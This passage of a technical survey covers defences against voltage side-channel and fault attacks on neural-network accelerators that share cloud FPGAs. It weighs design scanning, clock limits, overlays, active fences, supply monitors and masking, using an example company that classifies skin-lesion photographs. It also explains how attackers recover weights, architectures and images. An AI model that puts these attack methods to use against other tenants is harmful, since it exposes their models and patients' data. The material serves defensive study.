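The rule about inputs may require few changes from inference tenants, because fast accelerators usually place registers around their DSP blocks anyway to reach a higher clock frequency. Timing checks are more promising in the long run. Sensors of this kind vary in design, but all of them need to catch a signal before it has settled. If the provider fixes the clocks and rejects every path with negative slack, it should catch most of these sensors without knowing their designs, while a thorough loop search catches the oscillators. Zhang and colleagues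 proposed their rules without testing them, so how well this combination works is still unknown.

### Clocks and built-in monitors

A provider can offer tenants a few fixed clock frequencies and prevent them from shifting a clock's phase, which is the moment within each cycle when it ticks. These limits make timing checks more reliable. They also make sensors harder to use, because attackers normally adjust a sensor after loading it to account for delays that vary between chips and between positions on a chip.

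On their own, such limits mainly delay the attacker. Suppose a sensor works only if the tick falls within a certain 0.6 nanoseconds of a 4-nanosecond cycle. If the attacker can't adjust anything, each version has a 15% chance of working, so the attacker needs about seven versions on average. Each takes several hours to compile, so the delay is a day or two. The limits also prevent honest tenants from tuning their clocks to their own circuits. A design that could run at 240 MHz loses about 17% of its speed if the nearest permitted frequency is 200 MHz.

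The chip's built-in monitor on F1 contains three converters that each take 200,000 10-bit readings a second, according to La and colleagues. The lesion company's accelerator processes a photograph in 10 milliseconds, so one converter could take 2,000 readings per photograph, or about 110 for each of the 18 main layers of ResNet-18. That is enough to detect when one layer ends and the next begins. But at 200 MHz, 1,000 clock cycles pass between readings, so the monitor can't track individual pixels.

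The monitor is also rather coarse. If its 1,024 steps cover 3 volts, one step is 2.9 millivolts, so the 3-millivolt sag from the earlier example shifts a single reading by only about one step. An attacker who can average many runs would see smaller changes. The monitor is therefore a threat to the architecture of an unpublished network and to information about how busy a tenant is, but much less so to images.

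F2's ban keeps customers' circuits from using the chip's monitor, but drivers and management tools may still pass its readings to tenants, along with readings from the current sensors that many boards carry next to their regulators. A tenant that gets readings this way needs no sensor circuit, so checking its design can't catch it.

The provider needs these readings to detect overheating and excessive power use, but it can keep the raw values private and give tenants an average over each minute. At full speed, one average covers 6,000 of the lesion company's photographs. The averages would still show a neighbour when the company was working. To hide this too, the provider would have to give each tenant only the power used by its own region, if the board can measure it, or report nothing.

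### Letting the provider compile or supply the accelerator

Amazon performs only the last step of compilation, so its customers decide where every component sits. A provider could instead ask for source code and compile the whole design itself. Its software could then place each design's components at random within the tenant's region and set the timing rules without exemptions. Random placement would make sensors that depend on evenly spaced components less accurate. The DSP sensor would probably lose less accuracy, because Zhang and colleagues recovered the key with it in all eight positions they tried.

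Expert tenants would lose the most, because they arrange components by hand to shorten the wires and raise the clock frequency, and the provider's software may not do this as well. The provider would also pay for the computing time. Each compilation takes perhaps an hour or more, and designers often compile a circuit dozens of times.

A stricter service lets tenants use only accelerators that the provider has built, an option raised earlier for choosing neighbours. Such an accelerator is called an overlay if tenants program it with instructions and data, as they do with the tensor accelerator that Tian and colleagues attacked. An overlay keeps sensors out. It also lets a new tenant start within seconds, because there is nothing to compile or scan.

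The overlay itself must be correctly timed, so the provider should not use up its timing margin by overclocking it to get more work out of each chip. A correctly timed circuit gives the same result at the same clock tick whatever the voltage. If the provider overclocks the overlay, some results will be wrong, and which ones will depend on the voltage. A tenant that knows the right answers could use the errors as voltage readings. Gnad and colleagues warn that even one bit that varies with the voltage can be enough to recover an encryption key.

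The policy also has to apply to every tenant on the chip. If the lesion company used an overlay next to a tenant with its own design, that design could still include a sensor. The neighbour might also rent the same overlay to practise the attack. On a mixed chip, an overlay would therefore protect the company less than a private accelerator that the attacker can't copy. Even on a chip that runs only overlays, tenants can time their own jobs to learn how heavily others are using the memory or the link to the host.

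An overlay would suit the lesion company, but a tenant with a binarised network or an unusual number format may not find one that runs its model efficiently. For standard networks, overlays compete with GPUs, which are easier to program, so a provider may struggle to fill its chips with overlay customers alone.

### What honest tenants give up

Amazon's loop ban already rejects legitimate designs. In *Combinatorial Loop*, a thread on the company's support forum, DjordjeM described a circuit for F1 that could connect its lookup tables in different ways, depending on a stored value. One setting would have formed a loop, but the design never used that setting. Amazon's staff explained that the software can't detect this, and that a stray disturbance could flip the stored value and close the loop. They suggested adding a register, which fixes the problem but delays the signal by a clock cycle.

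A redesign isn't always possible. In 2019 another customer, Prigish, wanted to use a ready-made block that contained ring oscillators and asked whether there was any way around the ban. Amazon replied that it prohibits combinational loops. Such blocks often generate random numbers, because small irregularities in an oscillator's timing are a convenient source of randomness.

Tenants that protect themselves with masking need a constant supply of fresh random numbers. A ban on oscillators takes away a common way of generating them, and stricter scanners would also block the oscillator variants that still pass. The provider can solve this by building a random number generator into the shell and giving each tenant a separate stream. Tenants then have to trust that generator, but they already trust the provider with everything else on the chip.

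Tenants also have to show the provider their designs. Amazon lets customers encrypt the checkpoint, but La and colleagues regard this as only obfuscation, because anyone with the bitstream can work out the logic from it. They argue that scanning bitstreams instead of netlists protects tenants' designs better. Alrahis and colleagues disagree, because a bitstream can be turned back into a netlist, and a properly encrypted bitstream looks like random data, which no scanner can check. Their argument is stronger, because FPGADefender itself begins by turning the bitstream into a netlist.

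How much the tenant reveals depends on the accelerator. Some designs build the network's weights into the circuit, so the provider receives them with the netlist and may store them for years. The lesion company can avoid this by loading its weights into memory when the accelerator starts, so that the netlist contains only the open-source accelerator. The weights still pass through the provider's server, but they aren't archived with submitted designs or seen by an engineer who reviews a false alarm.

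The delay is minor by comparison. A 90-second scan adds about 1% to a two-hour compilation. Manual reviews take longer, and a tenant with an urgent fix might wait a day for an engineer to clear its design. If each of the 45 flagged designs in the earlier example takes four hours to review, the provider pays for 180 hours of skilled work a year, or about five weeks. La and colleagues stress that the provider must also maintain the scanner constantly, both to recognise new attacks and to stop it from refusing harmless designs.

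## Steadying or disguising the supply voltage

A provider that can't keep every sensor off a chip can try to make the sensors' readings less useful. It usually does this with an active fence, a set of circuits placed around or between tenants only to consume power. Most fences consist of ring oscillators. The provider installs the fence, so its ban on tenants' oscillators doesn't apply, and the protected tenant doesn't have to change its accelerator.

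A fence can steady the supply voltage by burning more power when the victim burns less, so that the total stays constant. Since a fence can only add to the load, that constant level has to be at least the victim's peak. If an accelerator peaks at 20 watts and averages 12, the fence burns at least 8 watts on average. A fence can also disguise the voltage by switching on and off at random. This requires no information about the victim and doesn't have to match its peak, but an attacker can still recover the victim's signal by averaging out the noise over many measurements.

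The aim of keeping power constant predates the idea of renting out shared FPGAs. *Constant Power Reconfigurable Computing* (Le Masle, Chow and Luk, 2011) proposed a controller for this purpose. *SHIELD* (Morid Ahmadi, Khalid and colleagues, 2023) lists that controller as a defence that tenants deploy for themselves, whereas the provider can run the fence in the later designs described here.

### The control loop and its delay

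A fence that steadies the supply needs a control loop. A sensor measures the voltage, a controller calculates how much power to add, and oscillators switch on or off accordingly.

SHIELD, the fence that Morid Ahmadi and colleagues built, protects a circuit for RSA encryption. The circuit works through its secret key one bit at a time, and a 1 requires an extra multiplication, which draws more power. When SHIELD's sensors detect a multiplication, the controller switches on one set of oscillators and adjusts its detection threshold to account for the power they draw. It adds another set each time a reading exceeds the new threshold. Once a reading falls below the threshold, or all the sets are running, it switches them all off and starts again. The extra power fills some of the low-power periods that would otherwise reveal a 0.

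The correction always arrives late, which limits what a loop can flatten. Suppose the victim's current rises and falls f times a second and the correction arrives τ seconds late. What remains is the difference between the current now and the current τ seconds ago. Relative to the original swing, its size is

2 · |sin(π · f · τ)|.

The ratio of the remaining swing to the original swing is close to zero for slow changes. It reaches 1 at f = 1/(6τ), where the fence no longer reduces the swing, and 2 at f = 1/(2τ), where the fence doubles it.

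Morid Ahmadi and colleagues measured how many sensor samples their loop takes to react. The delays in this table follow from their measurements, and the last two columns from the formula, which treats the loop as a pure delay.

| Sampling rate | Samples needed | Delay | Swings cut to a tenth | Fence stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MHz | 2.00 | 200 ns | Below 80 kHz | Above 0.8 MHz |
| 50 MHz | 2.88 | 58 ns | Below 280 kHz | Above 2.9 MHz |
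| 100 MHz | 3.28 | 33 ns | Below 490 kHz | Above 5.1 MHz |

The lesion company's accelerator starts a new layer about 1,800 times a second, so even the slowest of these loops could smooth out the differences in power between layers. It would not hide when each layer starts, because the current jumps within nanoseconds and the voltage shows the full change until the correction arrives. With a delay of 33 nanoseconds, a time-to-digital converter running at 200 MHz gets six or seven readings of that spike. The attacker can therefore still work out how long each layer runs from the time between spikes.

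Pixel values change too fast for any of these loops to follow. With a 200 MHz clock, a pattern that alternates every clock cycle has a frequency of 100 MHz, so a loop would have to react within 1.7 nanoseconds, a third of a cycle. A late correction is an inverted copy of what the victim did a moment earlier rather than random noise, so an attacker who knows the delay could partly undo it.

The board's voltage regulator has the same problem on a slower scale. Gerber (2025) found in *Adversarial Voltage Transients in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* that the regulator of a ZCU104 board switches about 800,000 times a second, so it can't respond to changes within one 1.25-microsecond switching period.

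Oscillators also correct voltage only crudely. Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023), in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*, recorded the voltage while switching a bank of oscillators on and off. The voltage briefly fell too far when they came on and rose too far when they went off. The effect may also depend on how many were running just before, which would make precise correction harder.

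Even an ideal fence would cancel the victim's voltage changes exactly at only one place on the chip, because voltage changes fade with distance. Suppose the two cancel exactly at the fence's sensor, but the fence's effect is 20% weaker than the victim's at the attacker's location. A fifth of the victim's signal then remains there, and the attacker needs 25 times as many traces, which is a useful gain even though the supply is far from steady.

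### Fences tested on encryption

Krautter, Gnad and colleagues (2019) introduced the sensor-controlled fence for shared chips in *Active Fences against Voltage-based Side Channels in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*. They placed ring oscillators between an attacker and a circuit running the AES cipher on a small Lattice FPGA, and the attacker needed about two orders of magnitude more traces to recover the key. Yan and colleagues put the increase at 167-fold, to about 300,000 traces. When a pseudorandom number generator controlled the oscillators instead of a sensor, the increase was about 60-fold.

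Diktopoulos, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness of active fences against SCAs for multi-tenant FPGAs*, tested a smaller, lower-power fence on a newer chip. The fence used less area and power than the circuit it protected, and with it in place an attack needed more than ten times as many traces.

In 2023, Glamočanin, Kostić and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss university, described a way to use more power in the same space. In *Active Wire Fences for Multitenant FPGAs*, each oscillator drives a wire that ends in a second small piece of logic. The wire charges and discharges with every oscillation, so it draws extra current. Half a wire fence lowered the voltage about as much as a complete fence of plain oscillators. Making the wires much longer helped less than the researchers expected, because the far ends were then further from the attacker's sensor.

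The attacker needed about 30,000 traces to recover a full AES key without a fence, a million with plain oscillators, and over six million with the wire fence. This was a hard test for the defense because the attacker's sensor sat at the edge of its region, close to the victim.

But the random control in that test came from a 7-bit shift register, which repeats after at most 127 steps. The attack did not exploit this repetition, but a more careful attacker could learn the sequence and subtract the fence's contribution. A provider should therefore use a generator whose output attackers cannot predict.

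Morid Ahmadi and colleagues compared SHIELD with random noise from always-on oscillators, using each to protect a 1,024-bit RSA key on a ZedBoard, a small development board. Random noise multiplied the number of traces an attack needed by 48, and used 110% more power and 57% more area. SHIELD multiplied it by 166, and used about 58% more power and 30% more area.

| Fence | Control | Board or chip | Victim | Rise in traces | Extra area | Extra power |
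|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krautter and colleagues, 2019 | Sensor | Lattice ECP5 | AES | 167-fold | 100% | 50% |
| Krautter and colleagues, 2019 | Random | Lattice ECP5 | AES | About 60-fold | 100% | Not stated |
| Diktopoulos and colleagues, 2022 | Own method | Xilinx UltraScale+ | Encryption | Over 10-fold | Under 100% | Under 100% |
| Glamočanin and colleagues, 2023, plain | Random | Sakura-X | AES | About 33-fold | 100% | Not stated |
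| Glamočanin and colleagues, 2023, wires | Random | Sakura-X | AES | Over 200-fold | 100% | Not stated |
| Morid Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023, noise only | Random | ZedBoard | RSA | 48-fold | 57% | 110% |
| Morid Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023, SHIELD | Sensor | ZedBoard | RSA | 166-fold | 30% | 58% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the boards, victims and measures of success differ. SHIELD appears to protect best for its overhead, but it was tested against the weakest attack, which used ring oscillators as sensors and only looked for peaks and valleys in the traces. RSA is also easier for SHIELD to protect because each key bit takes a whole multiplication, which is slow enough for the loop to follow.

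Morid Ahmadi and colleagues acknowledge that SHIELD only makes differential power analysis, which compares many traces statistically, harder and can't prevent it. They also tested statistically whether the traces depended on the data in any way. They detected a dependence within 5 traces on the unprotected circuit, within 50 with random noise and after about 200 with SHIELD. By that measure, SHIELD's improvement is about 40-fold rather than 166-fold.

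### What 166 times more traces would mean for inference

When an attacker tests guesses at a key or a weight against the measured power, as described earlier, the correlation ρ between the right guess's prediction and the readings depends on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

ρ² = SNR / (1 + SNR).

A wrong guess should give a correlation of zero, but chance produces values of around 1/√n when there are n traces. The right guess stands out once ρ is z times larger than that, so the attacker needs

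n = z² / ρ² = z² · (1 + 1/SNR).

When the signal is weak, 1/SNR is much larger than 1, and the number of traces the attacker needs grows in proportion to it. With z = 4 and an SNR of 0.01, the attacker needs about 1,600 traces. A fence that cuts the SNR 166-fold raises this to about 266,000, or 164 times as many. The same fence achieves less when the signal is strong. If the SNR starts at 1, the number rises from 32 to about 2,700, only 84 times as many.

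For a weak signal, then, 166 times more traces corresponds to 166 times more noise variance. The noise amplitude is the square root of that, about 13 times larger. (A fence that flattens the signal to a thirteenth of its size has the same effect.)

The fence does little to protect a secret that stays the same, because the attacker can record 166 times as many inferences to make up for it. If a model runs 1,000 inferences a second, an attack that needed one second of recording now needs 166 seconds. The attack on layer sizes by Tian and colleagues needed 15,350 inferences. With the fence it would need about 2.5 million, which take seven hours at 100 a second. The lesion company's accelerator runs only 20,000 a day, so the attacker would have to record for about four months. The fence is therefore more useful to the company than it would be to a busy service.

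A fence protects better when the attacker can observe the secret only once. In the earlier example, the attacker told malignant lesions from benign ones with 80% accuracy. If the noise is normally distributed and its amplitude grows 13-fold, that accuracy falls to about 53%, barely better than a coin toss. The same increase would reduce an attack's accuracy from 99% to 57%.

The attacker can't average over repeated runs, but it can recover a coarse version of a photograph by averaging neighbouring pixels, which usually have similar values. To offset 166 times more noise variance, it has to average patches of about 13 × 13 pixels, which reduces a 224 × 224 photograph to about 17 × 17. That might still show the outline of a dark lesion on pale skin.

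These calculations assume that a fence protects inference as well as SHIELD protected RSA, and that its noise varies independently from one reading to the next. If the oscillators switch slowly, neighbouring readings share the same error, and the attacker can filter out much of it.

### Tests on neural networks

There is little evidence on whether the encryption results also hold for inference. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of side channels and defences, calls noise injection simple and effective in practice but notes that it increases energy use. It cites one design that uses a ring oscillator to protect a model's computations. Etim and colleagues leave hardware-generated noise to future work.

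Yan and colleagues tested fences on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source neural network accelerator, running on a ZC706 board. The attack, described in *Mercury* (2023), uses a time-to-digital converter and a trained network to recover the sequence of a victim's layers. Without a defence, its error rate was no more than 1%. The error rate is the number of layers the attacker would have to add, remove or change to correct its answer, divided by the true number of layers.

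Yan and colleagues ran 200 randomly generated networks for each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Random noise from oscillators raised the attacker's error rate to 95% for the digit networks but only to 37% for the photograph networks. A sensor-controlled fence modelled on the one by Krautter and colleagues raised it to 98% and 74%, respectively. Both defences were baselines for Yan and colleagues' own method, which shapes the noise to fool a trained attacker.

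The fences made the stolen architectures wrong, but they could still be useful. Yan and colleagues trained the networks that the attacker had recovered. On digits, those recovered under random noise reached 96% accuracy and those recovered under the sensor-controlled fence reached 97%, compared with an average of 95% for the victims' own networks. On photographs, the recovered networks reached about 52%, compared with 60% for the victims'. A competitor who wants a working design for an easy task may therefore lose little accuracy because of the fences, though it could probably have designed such a network without spying.

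The test also favoured the defender, because the attack seems to have been trained only on traces without the noise, whereas a real attacker could rent a region beside the same kind of fence and train on traces recorded there. It favoured the attacker in that NVDLA ran at only 10 MHz and the sensor at 150 MHz, which gave far more readings per clock cycle than an attacker would get from an accelerator at cloud speeds. None of the fence tests described here measured how well an attacker can still recover images or weights, which matter more to the lesion company than its public architecture.

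### The cost in space and heat

Extra area can reduce the number of customers on a chip by a larger percentage than it adds to each accelerator. For example, if the shell takes up 20% of the chip and each accelerator takes up 25%, three tenants fit. If a fence increases each accelerator's area by 30%, each tenant needs 32.5% of the chip and only two fit, so the provider loses a third of its customers on that chip.

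Even if only one of the three tenants is protected, they don't fit, since 25 + 25 + 32.5 = 82.5%, which is more than the chip has available. But three unprotected tenants leave 5% of the chip unused, and a shared fence that fits in this space takes no capacity from them. A fence as large as the accelerator, the usual size in the AES tests, leaves room for only one tenant, so the provider may as well rent that tenant the whole chip.

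The area figures may be too high for a large accelerator. *Mitigating Voltage Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGAs* (Provelengios, Holcomb and Tessier, 2021) found that ring oscillators on Intel's Stratix 10, an FPGA of the size used in data centres, each used about 2.5 milliwatts. At that rate, 4,000 oscillators would use 10 watts and occupy about 0.2% of the chip's lookup tables. Yan and colleagues' fence added 10% to the lookup tables of their accelerator, far less than the fences around ciphers added.

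The 30% that Morid Ahmadi and colleagues report for SHIELD, by contrast, may be too low because they count only flip-flops, while oscillators consist mostly of lookup tables. The fence by Yan and colleagues, for example, used 8,251 lookup tables but only 170 flip-flops.

For large accelerators, heat is probably the tighter limit. Amazon's F1 service could switch off a board's clocks when power use exceeded 85 watts, according to Provelengios and colleagues. If the shell draws 10 watts and each accelerator draws 20, three tenants use 70 watts in total. If each accelerator needs 58% more power, the total rises to about 105 watts, and again only two tenants fit. The provider mainly loses the third tenant's rent, since an extra 11.6 watts per accelerator adds only about 100 kilowatt-hours a year, or $10 at 10 cents each.

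A provider can save most of that energy by running the fence only during sensitive work, which takes the lesion company 200 seconds a day. But if the fence starts with each photograph, neighbours can tell from its power use when the company is working, and can count the photographs even more easily than before. Running the fence at fixed hours avoids this, provided the company can wait until then to process its photographs.

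The fence also lowers the supply voltage of the accelerator it protects, which slows the accelerator's logic. Glamočanin and colleagues warn that the noise must not be so strong that the victim stops working correctly. The provider therefore has to check an accelerator's timing with the fence at full strength, and may have to use a slower clock.

### Whether neighbours provide useful noise

Neighbouring tenants also draw power, which might help mask the victim's activity. *Mitigating HW-Based Side-Channel Attacks in Multi-Tenant FPGA Environments* (Karachalios, 2024) measured this effect on a ZedBoard with an AES circuit as the victim. The table shows how many traces an attacker needed to find the first byte of the key. Karachalios took the figures for fences without neighbours from earlier work on the same board.

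| Other circuits on the chip | Traces for the first byte | Rise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | – |
| Signal processing and debugging circuits | 5,000 | 2-fold |
| One small cipher | 7,000 | 2.8-fold |
| Two small ciphers | 16,000 | 6.4-fold |
| Fence of 1,024 oscillators | 12,500 | 5-fold |
| Fence of 4,096 oscillators | 94,000 | 38-fold |
| Fence of 4,096 oscillators and two small ciphers | 120,000 | 48-fold |

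Neighbours helped, but much less than a large fence, and they added little to one. The kind of neighbour also seemed to matter, but a gap between 5,000 and 7,000 traces could easily be chance. When Glamočanin and colleagues repeated an attack on the same oscillator fence three times, recovering the first byte took about 37,000, 136,000 and 170,000 traces.

Morid Ahmadi and colleagues also expect additional tenants to make attacks harder, but neighbours come and go, and an attacker can rent the neighbouring regions itself and leave them idle. Busy neighbours can also weaken a sensor-controlled fence, because the sensor measures everyone's power use together. The fence compensates for a neighbour's activity as well as the victim's, and may have no oscillators left when the victim needs them. A provider should therefore size a fence for a chip on which only the attacker and the victim are active.

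### Cutting off tenants that overload the supply

Providers can also use voltage sensors to defend against a tenant that draws enough power to crash the board or cause errors in its neighbours' circuits. The clock shut-off mentioned earlier as a basis for exclusive windows provides this defence.

Provelengios and colleagues built a monitor of this kind on a Stratix 10. They divided part of the chip into four tenant regions and put nine ring-oscillator sensors in each. A processor on the same chip checks the sensors every 5 microseconds. If the oscillators in a region slow to 93% of their normal rate, the processor switches off that region's clock.

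The monitor prevented every crash in 1,000 attempts with a circuit that otherwise crashed the board every time. It responded in about 10 microseconds on average and always within 21, and the other three tenants' clocks kept running. The sensors took up less than 0.1% of the chip and the connection to the processor about 2%, so the monitor uses far less of the chip than a fence does.

Stopping the clock does not stop oscillators that run without one. Provelengios and colleagues also warn that their monitor may miss bursts shorter than 5 microseconds and that, although it prevents a crash, it is too slow to prevent timing errors in neighbouring circuits.

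*LoopBreaker* (Nassar, AlZughbi and colleagues, 2021) disables a malicious tenant's internal connections, which also stops oscillators that have no clock. This takes 1.5 microseconds, while the realistic attacks in its tests needed at least 12 to 26 microseconds to succeed. Overwriting the tenant's region with an empty design took 200 microseconds, too long to prevent a crash.

It is less clear how easily a voltage drop can corrupt inference. If the voltage falls far enough, signals arrive after the clock tick and the accelerator stores wrong values. In *Neighbors From Hell* (2020), Boutros, Hall and colleagues studied such attacks on deep learning accelerators on shared FPGAs. Moini and colleagues describe an experiment on a Stratix 10 in which even excessive power use did not make an image network misclassify. They attribute this to the circuit's generous timing margins and to redundancy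 in the network, where a few wrong values rarely change the answer.

Gerber had a similar result in 2025 with YOLOv3, an object-detection network, on an accelerator supplied by the chip's maker. The attack crashed the whole board, which then had to be switched off and on again, but it did not change the network's output. Other attacks have succeeded with more precise timing. Gerber describes an earlier one by Rakin and colleagues that corrupted a network by causing voltage drops while its weights were moving from memory to the accelerator. Etim and colleagues cite another that reduced a network's accuracy with precisely timed faults.

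A monitor guards well against crashes, which would delay the lesion company's results, but an unnoticed wrong diagnosis could harm a patient. To guard against wrong diagnoses, the company can run its accelerator below its maximum clock speed, so that signals still arrive in time when the voltage drops. It should also process some test images twice and check that the answers match. Using patients' photographs for this check would give an eavesdropper a second trace of each one.

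*Security of Cloud FPGAs* notes that run-time monitoring can detect only active attacks, because a passive sensor hardly disturbs the supply voltage. The monitor on the Stratix 10 responds when its oscillators slow by 7%, but the 3-millivolt sag in the earlier example slows logic by only 0.4%, and the victim causes that sag. A more sensitive threshold would cut off honest tenants with heavy workloads long before it detected a tenant that only measures the voltage.

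A fence, however, might help against some faults. In the attack by Rakin and colleagues, the attacker used a time-to-digital converter to follow the victim's computation and decide when to inject faults. If the fence hides that timing, the attacker has to inject faults at random or more often, which gives the monitor more chances to detect the attack.

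## Hardening the inference accelerator itself

A fence is meant to disguise the accelerator's effect on the supply voltage without changing the accelerator. A tenant that designs its own accelerator, or a provider that supplies one, can also change the computation so that its power use reveals less. Each method of doing this protects only some of the tenant's secrets, and some require restructuring or retraining the network.

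| Method | Secret it mainly protects | Change to the model | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Weights, and inputs if the host splits them | None, though retraining makes it cheaper | Extra logic or time |
| Channel-level parallelisation | Weights | None | A redesigned circuit |
| More folding | Class of the input | None | Throughput |
| Shuffling | Weights, positions of pixels | None | Small if the accelerator works sequentially |
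| Random delays | Weights, positions of pixels | None | Time |
| Swapping weight versions | Weights | Retraining | Memory, sometimes time |
| AIAShield | Architecture | None | Oscillators, and new noise for each model |
| Architecture obfuscation | Architecture | Restructuring, sometimes retraining | A little time or accuracy |

### Masking one step of a layer

A layer mostly repeats one small step, the multiply-accumulate: it multiplies an input by a weight and adds the product to a running total. Suppose the weight is 3, the input 120 and the running total 40. The new total is 40 + 3 × 120 = 400. For a masked version, let all arithmetic wrap around at 1,000, so that 1,260 becomes 260. (A real circuit would wrap at a power of two.)

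1. The circuit draws a random number, say 700, and splits the input into 700 and 120 − 700 = −580, which wraps to 420.
2. It multiplies each share by 3. The products are 2,100, which wraps to 100, and 1,260, which wraps to 260.
3. The running total of 40 is already in two shares, 790 and 250. Adding the products gives 890 and 510.
4. At the very end, someone adds the shares: 890 + 510 = 1,400, which wraps to 400.

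A different random number would change every intermediate value. This randomness defeats the usual attack on weights, which compares the measured power with predictions for known inputs. The multiplier never receives 120, so even the prediction for the right weight doesn't match the measured power.

The weight is still unmasked. If it is zero, both products are zero whatever the random number is, and an attacker who has practised on a copy might notice. Splitting the weight as well would hide this, but would turn one multiplication into four.

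Subtracting a random number hides an input only if the result wraps around, and ordinary neural network arithmetic doesn't wrap. Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2019) built the first masked inference hardware, *MaskedNet*, and found that without wrapping, the sign of the difference reveals information about the input. If a pixel is brighter than 128 on a scale of 0 to 255, subtracting a random number between 0 and 255 from it gives a positive result 75% of the time, compared with 25% for a darker pixel. They therefore calculated the sign bit in special logic that produces each bit together with its opposite, which keeps the number of switching wires nearly constant. They could still detect the sign bit after 40,000 traces.

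### Why activation functions are expensive to mask

After the additions, most networks apply an activation function, most commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In the example, let 0 to 499 stand for positive numbers and 500 to 999 for negative ones. The total of 400 is positive, so ReLU should keep it, but the shares, 890 and 510, both look negative. The circuit has to find the sign of the sum without adding the shares.

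It does this by working out the carries of the addition bit by bit, in masked form. For this it splits each bit into two shares whose exclusive-or (⊕, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1) gives the original bit. A carry depends on AND operations, and the AND of two split bits a and b has four parts:

a·b = a₀·b₀ ⊕ a₀·b₁ ⊕ a₁·b₀ ⊕ a₁·b₁.

If the circuit combined the first two parts directly, it would get a₀·(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀·b, which depends on the secret bit b. So it adds a fresh random bit r to the parts that mix the two sets of shares:

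c₀ = a₀·b₀ ⊕ (a₀·b₁ ⊕ r),  c₁ = a₁·b₁ ⊕ (a₁·b₀ ⊕ r).

Combining c₀ and c₁ cancels the two copies of r. The circuit also needs registers to hold the signals back until r arrives, because otherwise the forbidden combination appears for a fraction of a clock cycle. This design replaces one AND gate with four AND gates, four exclusive-or gates, some registers and a supply of random bits.

MaskedNet runs a binarised network, whose activation function needs only the sign of its input. MaskedNet computes the sign with a chain of 19 lookup tables, each with its own random bit. ReLU also has to keep or clear every bit of its input, which takes another masked AND for each bit. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, needs masked comparisons too.

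*ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 15-bit adder that masks every bit separately takes about 716 lookup tables and 45 random bits per clock cycle, while splitting whole numbers, as in the example with 120, needs only one more ordinary adder of 5 to 10 lookup tables.

### What masked accelerators cost

*BoMaNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) masks every operation bit by bit, which avoids the problem with the sign. Its masked adder takes 100 clock cycles to deliver a result, so the circuit rotates through 101 neurons to keep the adder in use. Storing the neurons' partial sums accounts for two-thirds of the extra lookup tables.

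ModuloNET instead changes the network to suit the defence. Dubey and colleagues trained the network to use modular arithmetic, in which values wrap around, so the circuit can mask whole numbers during additions and mask individual bits only where necessary. Accuracy fell from 99.04% to 98.77% on handwritten digits and from 88.60% to 87.83% on small colour photographs.

| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Clock cycles | Traces without a successful first-order test |
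|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues, 2019 (MaskedNet) | 2.7× | 1.8× | 2.3× | 100,000 |
| Dubey and colleagues, 2020 (BoMaNet) | 5.4× | 6.8× | 1.04× | 2 million |
| Dubey and colleagues, 2022 (ModuloNET, digits) | 3.1× | 4.5× | 1.00× | 1 million |
| Dubey and colleagues, 2022 (ModuloNET, photographs) | 1.9× | 4.1× | 1.01× | 1 million |

Without MaskedNet's random numbers, an attack recovered weights after 200 traces. With them, a first-order attack, which examines one point in the computation at a time, failed with 100,000 traces, but a second-order attack, which uses the combined effect of both shares, succeeded after about 3,700.

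BoMaNet's tiny slowdown is a poor predictor of how much a fast accelerator would slow down, because the unprotected design it is compared with performs one addition at a time. BoMaNet needs 2.9 million clock cycles to process one digit, about 400 times as many as MaskedNet.

These tests used oscilloscopes, low-noise boards and clocks of 1.5 to 24 MHz, so a neighbouring tenant with an on-chip sensor would probably need more traces. Noise also protects a masked circuit more than an ordinary one. Once noise dominates, the number of traces needed for a second-order attack grows with the square of the noise variance. A fence that raises the variance tenfold would then increase the number needed from 3,700 to about 370,000. A tenant that masks its accelerator therefore has good reason to want a modest fence as well.

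Dubey and colleagues warn that a masked circuit on an FPGA can start to leak at high temperature, voltage or clock frequency, because neighbouring wires influence each other. Mehta, Hashemi and colleagues reported heat-induced leakage from masked neural networks in 2024, according to the references in *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025). An attacker who shares the chip can heat it, so a provider should test masked accelerators on a hot chip.

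ModuloNET uses 96 random bits per clock cycle, which would be 19 gigabits per second at 200 MHz, but such a design can generate them itself from a short key. BoMaNet, for example, uses the cipher Trivium, which stretches an 80-bit key into as many as 2⁶⁴ bits. A random number generator in the shell would only have to deliver a new key occasionally.

### Masking a patient's photograph

MaskedNet, BoMaNet and ModuloNET protect a model's weights but not its inputs. In BoMaNet, the leakage test still detected the pixels as the circuit loaded them. The lesion company could avoid this by having its host computer split each photograph into two shares and send both, so that no unsplit pixel reaches the chip. That would double its traffic from 0.5% to 1% of the link's capacity. BoMaNet also outputs its result in shares, so the result can stay hidden until the host combines them.

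*A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* (2022) describes a single design that protects both weights and inputs, and reports that this protection requires 64% more area and 5.5 times the energy. However, the design is a custom chip rather than an FPGA implementation, and according to *BlackJack* (2023) it covers only fully connected layers.

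ReLUs, the steps that are harder to mask, are also comparatively rare in a larger network. ResNet-18 performs about 1.8 billion multiply-accumulate steps per photograph but only about 2.3 million ReLUs. A 200 MHz clock ticks 2 million times in the 10 milliseconds that the company's accelerator takes, so two masked ReLU units that each deliver a result per cycle would keep up. Multiplying both shares on the same multipliers would double the time to about 20 milliseconds. The accelerator would then work 400 seconds a day instead of 200, an increase the company could easily accommodate.

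This estimate leaves out rounding, max pooling and conversion between the two kinds of share, and none of the masked designs described here runs a network of this size. If the logic grew 1.9-fold, as it did in ModuloNET's photograph network, an accelerator that took a quarter of the chip would take almost half. If the shell took another 20%, only one other accelerator of the original size would fit.

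A tenant can reduce the overhead of masking by masking only part of the network. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues built a coprocessor that lets software switch masking on or off for each layer (*Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, 2023). A company that retrained only the last layers of a public network could mask those and leave the layers with public weights unmasked. To protect input photographs, it would have to mask the early layers instead, because they process the pixels.

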